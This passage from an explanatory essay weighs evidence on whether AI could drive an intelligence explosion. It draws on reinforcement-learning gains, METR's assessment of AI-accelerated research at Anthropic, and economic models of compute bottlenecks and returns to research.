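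In early reasoning models, reinforcement learning took only a small part of the budget, so a company could multiply that part by ten without spending much more overall. Once reinforcement learning takes a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute. This one-time room for growth may explain some of the speed of progress in 2024 and 2025.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts, which suggests that the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia then trained a small model for much longer, and it learned to solve some tasks that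 the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The answer may therefore depend on how long the training lasts. Both studies used far less compute than the leading companies do.

The method is hard to call a new idea about intelligence, since rewarding a program for success is decades old and DeepMind had used it for Go. The new finding was how well it works on a large pretrained language model. The accounting claim therefore holds in its narrow form, in which only new ideas about intelligence count against it. It is weaker if every new method counts, because the first gains were far larger than the added training compute can explain.

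Microsoft's account of the rest of its work supports the discovery claim. The company describes a simple approach to pretraining that emphasizes "empirically-driven iterative improvements" to architecture and data. A skeptic would expect a leading company to work in roughly this way, although one phrase in a company report is weak evidence of where the ideas came from.

### The speed-up of 2024

The rise of reasoning models shows clearly in public scores. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the ECI and three other measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes half of the time. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight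 kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later models' results.

On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Some smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the form of the speed-up is uncertain. Longer answers, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning also arrived within a few months of each other, so this method cannot separate their effects.

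WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers automatically. This pattern fits a method that works where companies can produce practice problems in bulk. Progress that depended on a better general understanding of intelligence would probably be spread more evenly.

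These scores, however, show no change to match OpenAI's drop in loss. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, assess public models with METR's combined scale, the METR Capability Index. Neither that index nor the ECI starts rising faster in early 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and a colleague suggested a reason in a research note of 5 December, as Techkoll reports. Models differ in how well they predict text, and separately in how well they use a long answer. Getting better at using long answers can raise scores while the loss stays nearly flat, as happened at OpenAI until 2025. If progress then shifted toward predicting text, the loss would drop quickly while scores kept rising at about the same rate.

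This is a hypothesis from a METR note, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports. It fits the history of GPT-4o and o3 well. It also implies that loss falling seven times faster doesn't make capability rise seven times faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

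METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called AECI, which includes unreleased models:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9× (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
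| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise on AECI, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If the pace doubled, AI would have raised it by about 80 percent of the old rate. METR also thinks that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

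The most important detail for the accounting claim is that the growth of Anthropic's training compute did not speed up, according to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). Faster growth in total training compute therefore cannot explain the doubled pace. The cause must be something else, such as better methods, better data, more compute for experiments, or a shift of training compute toward the stage where it helps most. Much of this list still counts as scaled input or engineering. If AI did most of the added work, however, the finding counts against the self-improvement claim, because AI that does ordinary engineering and trial and error would already be speeding up AI progress.

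### One speed-up at each company?

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI help caused the speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun in 2024, responds to METR's report by separating OpenAI's ECI trend from Anthropic's. The overall trend doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's did, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and its progress was roughly a straight line before and after. OpenAI's speed-up came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, at a time when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's might be the same gain, a year later.

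The objection explains the data simply, and the public scores of 2026 give it some support. OpenAI also has strong coding agents, so if such agents had doubled the pace of progress, OpenAI's trend should have bent a second time. METR's estimate of only 1.4 when it includes all developers also lends the objection some support.

But nostalgebraist's explanation has difficulties. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before the trend changed, so the explanation would require that reinforcement learning on a much larger scale came late. METR had also seen Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People without access to those figures cannot check whether they rule out the explanation.

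Another possible explanation for the apparent acceleration is model size. Anthropic's largest models had long been in its Opus family, but in 2026 it added a larger family, Mythos. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the data quite well. The new pace would then be 63 percent faster than the old one instead of 90 percent, so the jump would account for nearly a third of the apparent acceleration. The accounting claim predicts a jump from a bigger model. But METR found that a jump alone does not fit the data, and the steeper slope still needs an explanation.

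Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and no change in the speed of progress. The unreleased internal models make that reading difficult, but there are few of them, and some are not independent evidence. dprkay notes that two share dates with public models and are probably other versions of the same pretrained model. These two differ from the public versions by only about 1.6 points, or three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

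OpenAI and Anthropic may each have sped up when they began to exploit something they had neglected. OpenAI took up reasoning early while its pretraining stalled. Its scores began rising faster in 2024, and its loss began falling faster in 2026. Anthropic kept improving its pretraining and seems to have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning later, so its loss curve is smoother and its scores began rising faster in late 2025. If this explanation is right, much of the recent acceleration was catching up. AI could still have contributed substantially, especially in the second half of 2026, when the agents were best.

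### What the companies still withhold

Company records can settle questions that public data cannot. Only the developer can measure a base model's loss before later training changes the model, or score models it never released. The developer also knows exactly how much compute went into each model. For example, Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 took 5,000 times as much training compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, but this estimate depends on outsiders' guesses about GPT-4.5. OpenAI could confirm or correct it by releasing the actual compute figure.

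OpenAI's curve plots loss against time, so it is of limited use for the accounting claim. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If models trained with equal compute had nearly equal losses, scale would explain most of the progress. If newer models had much lower losses than older ones at the same compute, the improvement would have to come from better methods or data. Neither company has published such a plot.

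METR's access at Anthropic covered pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used in each area, according to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," which is plausible. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several possible interpretations, so publishing it might not end the argument.

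Another gap in the records is how companies calculate their efficiency gains. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. It calculates from its old scaling curve that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, and it reports a gain of about 3.3. Davidson guesses that rumors of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this. But some new methods work better at larger scale, so part of the gain exists only because the budget tripled.

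To remove that part, the company would train the 2026 methods with the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match the result, the gain at constant compute is 2.5. The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 is the contribution of scale-dependent innovation. Outsiders have so far been able to estimate this contribution only from tiny models. Davidson wants AI companies to publish these figures. Developers usually train a series of smaller models before a large run, so they probably have most of the numbers already.

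## What the evidence implies for AI improving itself

The self-improvement claim is a prediction, and skeptics usually defend it by pointing to how AI has improved so far. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubts that self-improvement will bring a fast takeoff in the near future. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the idea of AI quickly becoming far more intelligent than people rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Combined with the accounting and discovery claims, the skeptical argument has five steps:

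1. Most of the past gain in AI capability came from more compute, data and engineering.
2. Researchers found the better algorithms mostly by running many expensive experiments.
3. A company that automates its researchers gains a lot of research labor but no extra chips.
4. Extra labor cannot make up for the missing chips, either in experiments or in final training runs.
5. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips will therefore gain little, and their progress will slow down.

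### Why compute's share does not settle the matter

Even if compute accounts for most past progress, the skeptic's conclusion depends on how fast algorithms would improve without more of it. Suppose a company's training compute grows fivefold a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Compute then accounts for 59 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. But if the company stopped buying chips and its algorithms kept improving at the same rate, they would still be 243 times as efficient after five years. The skeptic needs a further reason to expect that rate to fall.

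If deep learning advances through trial and error, the experiments need chips, and a shortage of them could limit how fast AI improves itself. But people also have to propose changes, write code and interpret results, and AI can increasingly do that work. How much this speeds up progress depends on whether labor or compute is scarcer.

The assumption of fixed chips is deliberate, because new software can spread in days while a data center takes much longer to build. But the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes a slower feedback loop in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. That loop could speed up progress even if the skeptic is right about software.

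### When improvement feeds on itself

Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up research. But each discovery uses up an idea, and the next one is usually harder to find. Economists model these opposing effects with a formula based on work by Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find.

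If AI does all the research on fixed chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates, when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

Researchers can estimate r from history. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth of R^λ must exactly offset the growth of A^β, which gives

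r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

These are logarithmic growth rates, so threefold growth a year is ln 3, or 1.10. An r of 1 means that efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if the first took six months and no work were duplicated.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
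|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.07 | 6 months | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

If r is barely above 1, progress accelerates only slowly. At an r of 1.07, ten doublings take about four years, compared with five years at a constant pace and 20 months at an r of 2.

An r below 1 is not enough to support the skeptic's conclusion that automated researchers "gain little", because automation can still speed up progress substantially for a while. Suppose efficiency used to double every eight months, automation cuts the next doubling to one month, and r is 0.5. The two doublings after that take two and four months, so efficiency rises eightfold in seven months before the pace falls back to its old level. Without automation, efficiency would have less than doubled in that time.

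The formula also ignores the time research takes. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that if every round of improvement takes some fixed time, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gains. Progress could still be extremely fast, since a threefold gain every three months would multiply efficiency 81-fold in a year.

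### Estimates of r

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares its own result with earlier ones, including two by Ho and Whitfill that measure research inputs by the number of published papers.

| Field | Measure of research inputs | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Published papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
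| Computer vision | Published papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| AI in 2026 | Staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | Not given here | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Counting papers misses work that spreads between fields. For example, the Transformer depends on residual connections, which came from image recognition. Ho and Whitfill think including more outside research would probably raise r, because outside research grew more slowly than research at AI companies.

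The estimate of 1.07 is the yearly logarithmic growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 (about 2.5-fold), divided by that of company staff, 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). The efficiency figure gives most weight to reductions in the computing power needed to run a model, because that determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can support.

That estimate addresses only one of the paper's two conditions for an explosion. The other is that AI must become able to do new research tasks quickly enough that the tasks left to people don't hold up progress. The paper estimates that speed from METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. It assumes that research tasks vary in length the way METR's test tasks do, so that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. On that assumption, capability grows more than three times as fast as the condition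 requires.

Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. The paper warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest progress and in none of the slowest fifth. The simulations leave out any shortage of compute for experiments or final training runs, which is the skeptic's main concern.

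Counting compute as a research input lowers r, because companies' compute has grown faster than their staff. In a separate calculation based on OpenAI, Ho and Whitfill use logarithmic growth rates of 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. Giving compute two thirds of the weight, they get total input growth of about 1.15. With algorithms improving threefold a year, r is about 0.96, and it would be about 2.0 at the tenfold rate Ho later guessed for the frontier.

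Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough while people still do much of the research. They take r to be 1 and estimate that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the ECI. For progress to sustain itself, each added ECI point would then have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. In a separate survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think it is too generous to assume that a fourfold gain came with those 16 points, but even then each point would have added only about 9 percent, less than the 15 percent required.

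This puts the loop below the threshold, but that conclusion is uncertain. The 9 percent is an average over a period that began when AI coding tools barely helped, and Cunningham and colleagues think recent points are worth more. Their threshold also assumes that algorithmic progress is threefold a year. If it were tenfold, with the same growth in inputs, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent and the loop would already be above it.

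### Correcting for growing training runs

Most estimates of r come from years when training compute was growing rapidly, so they include gains from scale-dependent innovations that would not have occurred on a fixed number of chips.

Davidson illustrates the correction with the invented company, whose measured gain falls from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year when compute is held constant. The numerator of r falls from ln 3.3 to ln 2.5, which lowers r by about a quarter. This would change the prediction from acceleration to slowdown only if r had been between 1 and about 1.3. The estimate of 1.07 would fall to about 0.8, but the estimate of 1.89 would fall only to about 1.4.

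Davidson thinks the real effect is smaller, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress by comparing a new method with the one they used a few months earlier, and compute grows little in that time. The Transformer's widening lead over the LSTM, for example, does not count as new progress in such a comparison. If new methods arrive evenly through the year, measuring every three months would reduce Davidson's correction to less than a tenth.

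Ho, of Epoch AI, sees a more serious problem, arguing that existing models of an intelligence explosion ignore how training compute makes algorithms more efficient and so could greatly overstate what research effort achieves. In the retraining experiments, most of the gain came from two changes whose benefit depends on scale. Forethought calculated that holding compute at 10^18 FLOP would have halved algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. Halving r would bring even the estimate of 1.89 slightly below 1.

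The two views partly concern different data. Davidson's small correction applies to measurements inside companies, which outsiders cannot see. Public estimates probably need a larger correction, because they cover many years and often include models from before the Transformer. Ho also believes that progress is closer to tenfold than threefold a year, which would roughly double r and offset a correction that halved it. On balance, Ho now considers an explosion less likely, but does not think the bottlenecks rule it out.

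Past dependence on scale may also be a poor guide to what researchers would do with a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies found methods suited to ever larger runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. Researchers who knew their compute would stay constant would look for other methods, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. The reply is reasonable, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

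Scale dependence could even make an intelligence explosion more likely. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes a new group of algorithms worth using. If automated researchers took over after a large increase, they might find many unexplored ones. Data could also help get around the limit. Ho suggests that AI might make rapid progress by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, although those tasks may also work better with larger models.

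### Can labor replace experiments?

Automated researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Economists describe how far one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research output F as

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is labor, and γ is the weight on compute. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

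F = 2KL/(K + L)

If K and L both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times more labor raises it to 20/11, or about 1.8. However much labor the company adds, output never reaches 2, because experiments are the limiting factor. The table shows how much this depends on σ:

| Labor, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
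| 100 times as much | 2.0 | 3.7 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5 | No limit | No limit |

The skeptic's fourth step is therefore right if σ is well below 1, because output then has a ceiling. Self-improvement could keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, partly because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

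Compute can still be a serious constraint when σ equals 1. Ho and Whitfill consider this case with two thirds of the weight on compute, based on their guess at how companies divide their research spending. Doubling AI labor on fixed chips then multiplies research effort by only the cube root of 2, an increase of 26 percent. The same weighting cuts the effective r to a third, which brings all their central estimates below 1. An explosion would require an r above 3 before the adjustment.

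To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If companies can easily replace labor with compute, they should respond by buying much more compute per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which means compute and labor are good substitutes.

But frontier models were also growing, so an experiment at nearly full scale needed more compute every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor is useless without more experiments. The two estimates support opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion.

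Neither result is reliable, because the study has only 27 observations and much of the data is rough. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. In their second version, this means assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge the result could be badly wrong if the ratio did change.

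The second version also shows why better algorithms might not relieve the shortage. A method that halves the compute needed for an experiment also halves the compute needed for the final run. If the company uses the saving to train a better model, researchers have to test ideas at that model's level, so they can run no more frontier experiments than before. More accurate predictions from small experiments would help, because if a run a thousandth of the size gave the same answer as a full one, the same chips could test a thousand times as many ideas.

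### What the speed-up at Anthropic rules out

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, even though the growth of training compute had not sped up. This is a partial test of the view that compute limits how much extra labor can speed up progress. Davidson first wrote in a post that the finding rules out strong bottleneck views held by some economists. The post was revised six days later to say only that the finding counts against the most extreme view, that extra labor barely helps unless compute growth accelerates too.

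Suppose AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they reported. With equal weights, research output would rise 1.6-fold if σ is 0.5 and 2.3-fold if σ is 2. METR said it would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, a range that fits either value of σ. The difference would matter more later, because if σ is 0.5, output could never more than double however productive researchers became, while if σ is 2 it would have no ceiling.

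Davidson finds it more plausible that compute will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, but the evidence so far does not test this claim. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though it was not confident in that conclusion. Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

The test is also valid only if AI caused the speed-up, which nostalgebraist disputes. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused it instead, the finding is little evidence of whether AI labor can replace compute. Davidson replies that research effort must then produce more progress than expected, which also makes an explosion more likely, unless hiring or compute for experiments grew faster too. But if reinforcement learning gave a large gain that companies can make only once, as the earlier evidence suggests, that gain is a poor guide to later returns. Davidson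 concludes that the finding makes an explosion moderately more likely, but that it "could still go either way".

### Automating trial and error

Critics of the skeptical argument can accept the discovery claim and use it against the argument. If researchers find better algorithms mainly by trying things, AI does not need a deep theory of intelligence to replace them. It needs to propose changes, run tests and interpret the results, which agents already do in the NanoGPT speedrun and its variants. This is a strong objection to the view that self-improvement requires genius.

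It is a weaker answer to the shortage of chips. In METR's July test of agents on the speedrun, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. Even if AI labor had been free, the same money would have bought only about 1.1 to 1.4 times as many experiments. METR considered its setup wasteful, so a better one might leave more room for savings. But the figures show that compute can quickly limit trial and error once AI does the work.

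Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' performance in that test leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than people's did. They compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach and then find little more. But Claude Fable 5 came much closer to the best human result in a similar contest a few weeks later, so better models may keep raising the limit even if adding more copies of one model does not. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains.

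An AI with better judgment could save compute by avoiding bad experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which AI and human researchers made research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. This suggests progress in judgment as well as speed, although Anthropic ran the test on its own models.

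OpenAI's use of its chips also suggests that some AI labor is valuable. In July 2026 the company reported that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips running agents can't be used for experiments, so OpenAI evidently thought the agents were worth the lost experiments. However, the share may have started very small, and its growth doesn't show that unlimited AI labor would be useful.

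Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that University of Chicago researchers reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This makes an intelligence explosion on fixed chips less likely. Barnett's catalog seems to contradict that finding, since about half of its innovations needed no more compute than GPT-2, and the Transformer's published experiments ran on eight chips. Part of the explanation may be that inventing a method can take much less compute than learning its value at large scale. In 2017, for example, nobody could have measured how far the Transformer would outperform the LSTM at the scale of GPT-3.

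### Does progress in mathematics carry over?

In 2026 AI systems proved several results that mathematicians had sought for many years. This shows that they can do much more than recombine known methods, and it weakens any version of the self-improvement claim that assumes AI cannot have new ideas. Whether AI research will speed up in the same way depends largely on how many resources it takes to check an idea.

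A program such as Lean can check each step of a formal proof and determine whether the proof is correct. An AI system can therefore make thousands of failed attempts and still succeed with one correct proof, and it mainly needs compute for reasoning. There is no such test for a new architecture. Researchers have to train models with it, account for chance variation and tune the baseline they compare it against, and the result may change when the models are larger.

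The difference in compute can be enormous. With 100,000 chips, a company could run about 22,000 of the 110-chip-hour data tests described earlier in a day. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, at 2.8 million chip-hours, would take all of those chips more than a day. More AI mathematicians are therefore useful as long as there is compute to run them, while AI architects would soon produce designs faster than the company could test them.

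Some AI research is closer to mathematics because its results are easy to check. For example, a faster program for the same calculation should produce the same numbers in less time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with such work and least with architectures. But the gains from easily checked work may be limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast. If half of a training run's cost comes from a part that AI cannot improve, eliminating the other half would only double efficiency. AI could then cause a burst of progress that ends when the parts it cannot improve account for most of the cost.

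Mathematical ability could have a larger effect by reducing the need for experiments. For example, the theory behind μP let researchers tune a small model and use its settings for a much larger one. An AI system that found many such rules would be replacing compute with reasoning, which the skeptic's fourth step rules out.

However, μP needed correction by experiment, and the coefficients that Kimi K3 calculated for Muon came closer to the supposed ideal but made training worse, which only a training run could show. How far progress in mathematics carries over therefore depends on whether deep learning has reliable laws that AI can find from small experiments, and success in mathematics does not show that such laws exist.
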